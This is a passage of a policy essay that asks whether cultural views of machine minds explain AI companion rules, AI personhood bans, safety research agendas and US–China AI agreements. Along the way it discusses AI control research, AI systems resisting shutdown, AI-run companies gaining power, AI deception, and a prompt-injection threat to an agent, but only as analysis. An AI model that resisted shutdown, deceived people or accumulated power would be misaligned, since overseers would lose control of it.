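This reply is weak because it uses acceptance to explain both light rules and strict ones. It also implies that Japan, the techno-animists' main example, should have needed limits early, yet Japan's AI Promotion Act contains nothing about companions. Shinto could hardly be the reason for acceptance if, as defenders might argue, Chinese people are now more at ease with chatbots than Japanese people are.

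Demand for AI companions extends beyond East Asia. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

China's regulation of video games, which nobody attributes to beliefs about non-human minds, explains the Measures better. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, note that the country already restricted how long minors could play and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode". The new rules extend the same tools to AI.

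The suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida also influenced the Chinese debate. He had talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months, and his mother sued the company after his death. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case, although China had no equally publicised case of its own. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body added dependence on humanlike AI to its list of AI risks.

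Some of the details are consistent with Confucian ethics. The Measures forbid a machine to play certain roles in a child's life, such as girlfriend or uncle, but allow others. Just Security cites a Beijing newspaper's finding that only four personas remained in Maoxiang's mode for minors, all tutors or homework helpers.

The Confucian explanation fits the rules for elderly users less well. Xin reports that the December 2025 draft, released for public comment, would have barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. Regulators deleted that ban from the final text, although Confucian respect for parents should have been a reason to keep it.

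Other changes made the rules easier for companies to follow. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and separate consent before a company trained its models on users' conversations. The final text dropped the human takeover and limited the consent rule to sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that officials would soften the consent rule because it would have hurt China's ability to compete in AI.

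### California's law, and what legislators took out of it

New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025. California's, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026, a few months before China issued its final rules. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"), Xin compares the two American laws with China's draft. The table uses China's final rules instead.

| | China | California | New York |
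|---|---|---|---|
| Who must learn that the companion is AI | Every user | Anyone it could reasonably mislead, and users known to be minors | Every user |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours, to watch the time | Every three hours for minors, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human |
| Emotional dependence | Providers may not induce it or aim for it | No ban | No ban |
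| Special rules for minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 for other companions | Measures against sexually explicit content | None |
| Risk of suicide | Intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to crisis services; publish the procedure | Refer the user to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Regulators can fine providers or stop the service | Injured users can sue for their losses or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is more | The attorney general can seek up to 15,000 dollars a day |

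All three laws require providers to disclose that the companion is AI, interrupt long sessions for at least some users, and respond to talk of suicide. Similar harms led to similar rules in places with very different religious histories. But this isn't strong evidence that culture makes no difference, because the laws aren't independent. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts of it.

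California's notice must state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Like China's notice, it does not address whether the chatbot is conscious.

A company that broke New York's law for 30 days could owe $450,000, 15 times the largest fine under China's law. China's main advantage in enforcement is that its regulators act before anyone sues. Providers there must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

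The biggest difference in substance concerns dependence, and Xin offers a cultural explanation for it. Xin argues that American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool and its user as a rational individual who may decide how close to get to it, while Chinese regulators see the user as someone with family and social ties that a machine can damage. This explanation rests on beliefs about people and doesn't depend on any views about whether machines have minds.

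The history of SB 243 suggests that the explanation is at best incomplete. As introduced, the bill would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and legislators removed the clause. They also removed a requirement for independent audits after business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

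Some Californian legislators wanted to restrict addictive design, but they faced organised opponents. American courts have also extended free speech protection to computer code and to platforms' decisions about what to show users, which makes such restrictions legally risky. China's regulators faced no comparable constraint from courts. If California had passed the original bill, the contrast that Xin attributes to views of the individual would have been much smaller.

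Other states are moving closer to China on this point. Oregon and Washington have passed laws, effective from January 2027, that forbid chatbots from using certain manipulative tactics on minors, such as pretending to feel abandoned.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone further than China and legislated on what AI is. By mid-2026, at least nine state legislatures had considered or passed laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs a group called The Harder Problem.

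Idaho passed the first state ban on AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Rost lists further bills in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) puts the number of states with an explicit ban at four or more by November 2026.

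The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains the most explicit statement about machine minds. As introduced, the bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" in state law, and they could not be considered conscious or self-aware. They also couldn't marry, own property or serve as company directors. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026.

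A legislature can't change a thing's properties by classifying it in law. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of import duty, although botanically they are fruits. Similarly, if a future AI system could suffer, its legal classification in Ohio would not change that.

### Souls, rivers and lawsuits

The sponsors of these bills have given very different reasons for them. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the Christian doctrine that God made humans in his image. This is the clearest example among these laws of a religious view of minds leading a politician to propose a rule about machines. It is also close to what Yam and colleagues would predict for a society with a Christian past.

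However, seven of his bill's 12 sections concern liability and safety, and only one concerns sentience and consciousness. Owners would be responsible for harm their AI causes, even if a developer had labelled it "aligned" or "ethically trained". Developers could be liable for defects. Holding a parent company responsible would still require showing, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary or directly controlled the decisions.

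All of these duties would remain if the legislature deleted the sentence about sentience, and a separate section already provides that an AI system can't bear liability. The religious belief may have led the sponsor to write the bill, but the bill's practical effects don't depend on that belief.

The Oklahoma bill's sponsor expressed concern that companies would shift "accidents onto the AI". Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) share this concern about companies escaping accountability in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, though they also reject robot rights on philosophical grounds. Pope Leo XIV's warning about AI rights was also about responsibility.

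So far, though, companies have tried to avoid liability without claiming that their chatbots are persons. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes Character.AI's attempt to have the Florida lawsuit dismissed. The company argued that its users had a free speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law didn't apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. A ban on AI personhood would not have helped the boy's mother, because both arguments were about the rights and duties of humans and companies, but Ohio's clause on defective AI might have.

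In other states, AI was a secondary target. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for non-human entities, calling it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". His bill lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. Idaho's law similarly groups AI with animals and "environmental elements". Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood.

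These laws reject one view of non-human minds, or at least its legal consequences. People who think of a river as a relative, as many Indigenous people do, may want the law to recognise it as a person, and the bans rule that out. But developers and farmers can oppose rights for rivers simply because a river with rights could sue them. The bans also leave corporations, which have no souls, as legal persons, so the legislators can't have been applying a general principle that only beings with souls may be persons.

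Counting states would exaggerate the evidence for any of these motives. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories and its definitions, so the three aren't independent evidence of what Americans believe.

Rost objects that the bans treat an open scientific question as settled. He thinks no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance of AI with some inner experience within ten years. He proposes that the bans expire unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report trigger a review. Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, who analysed the state bills with Austin Smith in *Denying Personhood to AI* (May 2026), also think a ban is premature, judging by the title of their September op-ed, which the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship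 lists.

Rost overstates the danger when he says that these laws close the question permanently, since any legislature can repeal its own statutes. He argues more convincingly that institutions may stop studying it. He compares the bans with a 1996 measure that prohibited America's public health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. The measure didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 per cent.

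### Europe's electronic persons

Worry about liability has also led politicians to propose legal personhood for AI rather than a ban on it. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament considered who should pay when a robot that learns for itself causes damage its makers couldn't have foreseen. The options it listed included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and the creation of "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they caused.

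An electronic person would have worked rather like a company. It could have held money or insurance, and a victim could have claimed against it without proving which programmer had made a mistake. The law could have given a robot this status without anyone believing it was conscious, as it already does with companies.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and a picture of them distorted by science fiction. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who signed the letter, accused manufacturers of trying to avoid responsibility for their machines.

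The European Commission never proposed the new status. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that legal personality for AI was unnecessary. In 2020 the Parliament changed its position and stated that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU instead updated its rules on defective products to cover software. The updated rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

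Saudi Arabia, like Europe, was an unlikely place for the idea of AI personhood. In October 2017 it announced at an investment conference that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, despite Islamic teaching on the soul. The announcement seems to have been mainly publicity.

### Would rights make AI harder to switch off?

The dispute over personhood matters most for AI safety if a future system is both dangerous and a plausible candidate for rights. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue that giving AI rights in that case would be disastrous. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

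Hoel and Aguirre distinguish two ways AI could become a person. One is as a *natural* person, as humans are, with rights that no government may take away. They think this requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They consider current systems unlikely to be conscious, and think even a conscious one would probably not qualify, because today's AI often runs as many copies with no single lasting self. Hoel doesn't rule out machine persons in principle, and in Hoel (2026), *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, he rejects excluding AI merely because it runs on silicon.

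AI could also become a *juristic* person, as companies are, because this is convenient for business. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. They fear that almost any such right would lead to others until AI systems had taken power away from humans, an outcome they call a "rights monster". This might happen through companies, which can own land, hire people and sue. An AI that ran ten thousand of them could do all of this faster than its human competitors, and a court would have no director to send to prison.

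To prevent this, they want every AI system to be registered, to be under human control, and to make decisions that a court can understand. They also recommend designing AI to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If scientists knew which designs produce consciousness, this could satisfy both people who worry about AI suffering and people who worry about losing control of AI.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon argue that even an AI with the rights of a natural person could lawfully be switched off. They ask what American law should do if somebody builds an AI that deserves rights. They don't want rights for current systems, and they don't recommend building systems that would deserve them.

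Their argument depends on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. A kill-switch destroys the system, while an off-switch suspends it and stores its *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) and current state so that it can resume where it stopped. If an AI person had a right to continued existence, deleting it might violate that right, but pausing it usually would not.

The law already lets governments restrict people's liberty to protect others, even when those people have done nothing wrong. Alexander and Simon cite quarantine, pretrial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment. Governments must also protect humans' right to life. A court would weigh that right against the AI's interest in running without interruption, and Alexander and Simon expect courts to favor safety in almost every case that matters.

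They regard AI-run companies as an easier problem, because a state that creates a company can also dissolve it. This doesn't fully answer Hoel and Aguirre, because dissolving a company ends its power to sign contracts but doesn't stop a program running on servers in another country. The company may also have spent years acquiring money and allies before it is dissolved.

Switching off a dangerous system without deleting it has weaknesses too. Engineers have to guard the stored files against theft for as long as they exist. And if every safety review finds the system too dangerous to restart, it will stay off forever, which is hard to distinguish from death.

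Legal rights for AI need not delay an emergency shutdown as much as opponents might fear. Officials can often quarantine a person first and hold a hearing later. If the same rule applied to AI, they could shut down a rogue system that was attacking a power grid before hearing the legal arguments.

Alexander and Simon also think that rights could make AI safer, because a system that expects fair treatment has less reason to resist. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein make a related case for basic economic rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property. They argue that an AI with no rights has little to lose by turning against humans, while one that can trade with them would risk losing future income.

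The Prisoner's Dilemma shows when this could work. Suppose each side earns 70 points a round if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, while a side that defects against a cooperator earns 100. Suppose also that one betrayal ends cooperation for good, and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Cooperating is worthwhile if

70 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 100 + 30*p* / (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Contracts and property rights help by making another round more likely.

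The calculation works only if the loser of one round can still play the next. An AI able to seize everything at once would face no later punishment, so the prospect of future trade wouldn't restrain it. Economic rights might therefore make moderately capable systems safer without protecting anyone from the most powerful ones. Hoel and Aguirre would add that these rights help a system become that powerful.

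Both sides in this dispute work mostly within Western law and philosophy, yet they reach opposite conclusions about AI rights. They disagree largely because they make different predictions about how AI systems and institutions would behave. Researchers could begin to test one of these predictions by telling some AI agents that a shutdown is temporary and others that it is permanent, and comparing how often they resist. The agents might behave differently if they detected signs of a test, but the results would still be more useful than a law declaring that AI agents have no feelings.

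## Whether culture shapes what safety researchers study

Nobody will run that shutdown experiment unless a researcher finds the question interesting and a funder agrees. Culture could therefore affect AI safety without affecting any law. For example, Japanese researchers might study how people and robots can live together while British researchers study how to stop an AI system from escaping, because they grew up with different ideas of what a machine is.

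If culture shapes what safety researchers study, countries should differ in the programmes they fund, the agendas of their safety institutes, the topics of their papers and the beliefs of their researchers. These differences would have to remain after allowing for money, talent and access to the strongest models. Rich countries publish more on almost everything, so the share of a country's safety papers on a topic is more informative than the number. Researchers studying whether the most capable models deceive people need access to those models, which mostly come from American companies.

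### Japan's guides and robots

Japan's AI Safety Institute, J-AISI, opened in February 2024. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and lists physical, psychological and economic risks. The definition doesn't mention loss of human control. Much of the institute's work gives companies practical help, such as guides to data quality and to *red teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It has also released a free tool for testing AI systems. According to J-AISI (2025), its partner institutes' projects include automated red teaming and a dataset on disinformation.

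Ichikawa's theory that Japanese people worry less about future AI could explain why the definition leaves out loss of control, but so could a shortage of staff. J-AISI had about 30 people in March 2026, some of them part-time. It estimated that the American institute had about 60 and the British one about 200, which means Britain had roughly 12 times as many per capita as Japan. J-AISI attributes its small staff to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay.

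The Japanese government plans to double J-AISI's staff and have it evaluate AI models. If the institute starts testing for loss of control once it has more engineers, the earlier lack of such tests probably had little to do with Shinto.

Japan's Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research, is a better candidate for a cultural effect. One of its goals is to create robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people by 2050. *Moonshot Goal 3*, from JST, the government agency that runs the programme, describes 14 projects chosen in the 2026 financial year. One is a humanoid carer called AIREC, which is supposed to communicate through emotions generated by its own body. Another team hopes robots with a humanlike sense of touch will become "part of the family".

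Techno-animists would expect this kind of language, but JST justifies the programme by pointing to Japan's low birth rate and ageing population, and several teams cite a shortage of workers. None of the 14 descriptions mentions the robot's own welfare, not even the one about a robot with emotions. Safety mostly means avoiding physical accidents. For example, one team is designing hands and arms that are unlikely to hurt anyone even if the control system fails.

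Japanese officials don't seem to assume that people will be comfortable with robots, either. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* sets a 2030 target for robots that more than 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with. A robotics group at J-AISI is studying how to assess psychological risks, such as a robot making intimidating remarks.

### Control and evaluation in Britain and the United States

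British and American safety researchers pay more attention to what a model might do against its developers' wishes. In *evaluations*, they test whether it can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. In *control* research, they assume the model may be working against them and look for ways to prevent harm anyway, such as having a weaker but trusted model check its work. *Interpretability* researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its answers.

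Britain's AI Security Institute works on evaluations and control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under human control. Much of the American work happens at the companies that build the strongest models, where researchers can study systems before release.

If a fear of artificial beings inherited from *Frankenstein* produced this agenda, we would expect something similar in France. But the French government set up its AI safety institute in early 2025 as a network of existing public bodies, with no separate legal status. In structure, it is closer to J-AISI, which calls itself a "virtual organization", than to the British institute.

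American priorities have also changed too quickly for culture to explain. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute was less than two years old, and Americans' views of machine minds had not changed in that time.

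### China's growing output

Safety research in China has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. Its July 2026 report counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). China's religious traditions can hardly explain output nearly quadrupling in two years, even if some of the increase comes from changes in how Concordia counts.

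Many topics in Chinese AI safety research would be familiar to researchers in London or San Francisco. In 2024 they included removing dangerous knowledge from models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. Interpretability was less common then, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers Chinese work on it from 2026.

Official interest in loss of control has also changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging it as a risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

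New products can change priorities faster than philosophy does. In early 2026 many Chinese people began using OpenClaw, an Austrian programmer's AI agent that can operate a computer for its user. China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. Chinese standards bodies were soon planning security tests for agents.

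Shortages of money and computing power also limit what Chinese researchers can study. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese companies tend to treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that a shortage of computing power reduces testing. Twenty of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified are at universities. Nick Corvino, who surveyed students in Beijing about AI, said in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

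### Yi Zeng's symbiotic society

Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has made the best-known Chinese proposal for humans and AI to live in harmony. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem that Western researchers also discuss. Developers now train models partly by having people judge the models' answers, but people won't be able to judge the work of a *superintelligence*, an AI far more intelligent than any human.

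Zeng and colleagues want outside oversight, with humans making the final decisions and automated tools searching the model for bad values. They also want to build AI that cares about others. The AI would first develop a sense of self, including an awareness of its body and of how its actions affect others. It could then learn to distinguish its own thoughts from other people's and to feel their distress as its own. They hope that moral intuition and reasoning would grow from this empathy, and cite early experiments in which software agents designed along these lines put others' interests before their own.

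They also expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They think humans will have to change their values too, so that both sides can agree on rules for a shared society.

The paper by Zeng and colleagues uses the Confucian thinker Wang Yangming's teaching on good and evil to describe today's AI. They write that a model contains neither before training and picks up both from human data. Training with human feedback is supposed to teach the model to distinguish the two, but they think this fails because the model doesn't really understand anything.

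However, they also use Descartes to make much the same point, and they base their account of empathy on the work of Patricia Churchland, a philosopher in California who traces morality to mammals' care for their young. The proposal would be the same without the passage on Wang. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian pioneer of AI, made a similar proposal in August 2025, saying that developers should give AI "maternal instincts".

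Zeng's views also fit poorly with techno-animism. He and his colleagues don't think today's AI has a mind, because in their view a machine without a self cannot think. They also warn that a superintelligence could cause irreversible catastrophe, and propose harmony as a way to prevent it.

Zeng and colleagues' plan conflicts with the advice of Hoel and Aguirre, who want AI to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. A machine with a sense of self might be kinder but might also have more reason to resist being switched off. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that understands other minds could use that understanding to deceive people, which is one reason their plan includes outside oversight.

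Zeng and colleagues have less of an answer to a problem with changing human values. If an AI persuaded people to want whatever it wanted, the project would count as a success when measured by agreement between humans and AI. They propose firm limits to protect human safety, but they also expect future AI to help revise the principles.

### Where people study AI welfare

Research on *AI welfare* is the study of whether AI systems could be harmed and what humans would then owe them. If animist traditions made people concerned about machine minds, we would expect this research to be concentrated in East Asia, especially Japan.

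The best-known efforts on AI welfare are American and British. The Collective Intelligence Project gives as examples Eleos AI, an American non-profit that studies AI consciousness and welfare, and Longview Philanthropy, a London organisation that advises donors. New York University has a centre that studies the moral standing of animals and AI. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and a few months later it let some models end persistently abusive conversations.

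Major papers also come from the United States and Britain. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report that helped to establish the field, came from researchers at institutions in both countries. So did *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which has nine authors at seven institutions, including Cambridge and Berkeley.

East Asia has some related research. Zeng and colleagues want humans to respect the privacy of advanced AI, and the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai runs a company in Tokyo that has worked on artificial consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have argued for giving AI economic rights. Goldstein works at the University of Hong Kong but trained as a philosopher in the United States. A search in English will miss some work in Japanese, Chinese and Korean, but there would have to be a lot of it to reverse the pattern.

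The prediction fails, but this is only moderate evidence against the theory, because AI welfare research depends heavily on private donors, who are mostly in the United States and Britain. According to EconoTimes, foreign non-profits can fund work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner. A philosopher in Beijing who cared deeply about machine suffering might therefore find nobody to fund a study of it. Japan has fewer legal obstacles, and its government already spends money on robots with emotions, so the lack of a large field there is harder to attribute to funding or law.

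Culture may still have influenced where the field developed, but through a different tradition, animal ethics. Several of the field's leading figures, including Jeff Sebo in New York and Jonathan Birch in London, also work on animal ethics. Many English-speaking philosophers in that area follow Jeremy Bentham, who argued in the eighteenth century that what matters is whether a being can suffer. People who already apply this standard to crabs and insects can easily apply it to software without believing in souls. They also reject the anthropocentrism supposedly typical of the West.

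### What AI researchers believe

Researchers' beliefs about machine experience are close to the public's. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as having a viewpoint of one's own, with perceptions and feelings.

| | AI researchers | American public |
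|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that developers should never build such AI | 17% | 41% |
| Agree that governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |
| Agree that it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

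The two groups differed much more on policy about whether to build machines that can feel than on when such machines might exist, perhaps because researchers' careers depend on building AI.

Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while most researchers didn't. A researcher can therefore expect AI to become extremely capable, and worry about losing control of it, without thinking it will feel anything or having a theory of machine minds.

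Dreksler and colleagues compared a profession with a national public, so their main results can't show whether Chinese and American researchers differ. Researchers disagreed so much among themselves that a difference between countries would be hard to detect. Their estimates for 2034 had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two countries, a survey would need roughly

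*n* = 16 × (32 / 10)² ≈ 160 researchers from each country.

An older survey did find a large regional difference, though on another question. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia typically gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. All of them had published at the same two conferences, so the difference existed even within one profession.

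Grace asked when powerful AI would arrive, and someone who expects it soon may not expect it to be dangerous. If anything, researchers who thought it was only 30 years away had more reason to work on controlling it, yet that field developed mainly in the United States and Britain. The answers also predate ChatGPT by six years, and many researchers have since changed their forecasts.

### The Singapore Consensus and a shared literature

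In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their document, the Singapore Consensus, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also encourages rivals to cooperate where they all benefit, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

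Researchers from China and the United States could agree on this list of topics without settling what a machine is. But agreeing on topics is easier than agreeing on how to divide a budget among them. A Chinese laboratory could endorse the whole list and spend nearly all its money on preventing misuse, while a British one could spend most of its money on control. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and people who think the whole field is misguided were unlikely to come.

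Governments have built other links between researchers. A network that compares methods of testing AI has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Union (J-AISI, 2026). China isn't a member, but in February 2025 it launched a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to it alongside researchers from Oxford and Berkeley.

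Many Chinese researchers also work in the United States. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. Shared training therefore mostly means training in American methods. If Chinese and American researchers now have similar priorities, their cultural traditions may never have mattered much, or American universities and companies may have weakened the influence of Chinese traditions. Comparing Chinese researchers who studied abroad with colleagues who never left could help distinguish these explanations, if the two groups had similar views before the first group left.

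Even researchers who stay in China read much of the same work. Most of the 57 references in Zeng and colleagues' paper on harmony between humans and AI are by Western authors, and only one is a classic of Chinese philosophy.

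## Whether different views of machines obstruct international agreements

Chinese and American researchers can read the same work even when their governments agree on very little. But an international agreement imposes obligations, and a government might refuse them if its idea of what a machine is differs from that of other governments. The Collective Intelligence Project expects differing national views of AI to make global standards harder to reach.

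### Clashing values or misunderstanding?

The pessimistic case is that treaties depend on shared meanings. Suppose several governments are negotiating a treaty to prevent "serious harm from AI". A government that regards AI as a tool will count injured people and damaged property, while one that thinks an AI system might suffer will also want to count harm to the system. They may argue over the definition until the talks fail, or sign the treaty and then enforce different rules.

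*Lost in Translation* (2026) gives this argument some support. Its participants said that widely used AI ethics frameworks rest on particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness, so they often fail in other cultures. But the participants were discussing values rather than whether machines have minds, and they also blamed rigid institutions and unequal participation.

Governments can avoid much of the problem by defining AI by what it does, because people with different religious beliefs can still agree on whether a machine meets such a definition. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its signatories include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan.

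*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) argues more broadly against treating the ethics of different cultures as incommensurable, or having no common measure. It argues that this view risks a stalemate in which nobody can cooperate without giving up core values, and that it overlooks how cultures change.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues are more optimistic in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). The group includes Yi Zeng, who advocates a symbiotic society, and drew on a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. They consider mistrust one of the biggest obstacles to cooperation on AI, but argue that misunderstanding causes more of it, and fundamental disagreement less, than people often suppose.

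Scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe China's social credit system as a collection of separate schemes, with scores coming mostly from financial institutions, but many people in the West think it gives every citizen a single score. Westerners also tend to assume that China is lax about privacy, even though its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet data privacy standards. Chinese observers often treat the United States as typical of the West and miss how much European privacy law differs from American law.

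However, officials can understand a rival and still want to beat it. In November 2026, the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Better translations of Chinese policy papers would be unlikely to have prevented that. AI rules may well fragment, but along strategic rather than cultural lines. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

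ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue that governments can agree on practice even when their values clash. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a particular case without agreeing on the principles behind it. The philosopher Charles Taylor gives the example of human rights, which Buddhists and Western philosophers can both support although they disagree about how special human beings are. Similarly, a Catholic might oppose autonomous weapons because only humans can bear moral responsibility, a Buddhist because killing is wrong, and a general because the weapons might hit his own troops.

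The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that rules everyone can accept for their own reasons may be too "thin" to have real content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications should be sturdier than a rule with one. Their reply is persuasive when the rule is specific. Inspectors can check whether an army still has landmines, whatever each country's reasons for banning them, but there is little they could check about a promise to keep AI "human-centric".

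Their example of the treaty banning nuclear weapons also supports a less hopeful conclusion. They argue that the treaty would have been impossible if states had needed to settle fundamental ethical questions first. Different values didn't stop countries with many different religions from joining, but military interests have kept out every country with nuclear weapons, the states that matter most to the treaty.

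### One agreement with two names

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

Each government published its own account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version.

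| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

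Trump introduced the American term after posting on social media that he disliked the word "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). His administration uses the term for AI as a whole, not in the safety researchers' narrower sense.

Domestic politics and Trump's taste in words explain the American wording much better than a belief in powerful machine minds does. We would expect people with that belief to be especially worried, but *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. This reverses the familiar contrast between fearful Westerners and relaxed East Asians.

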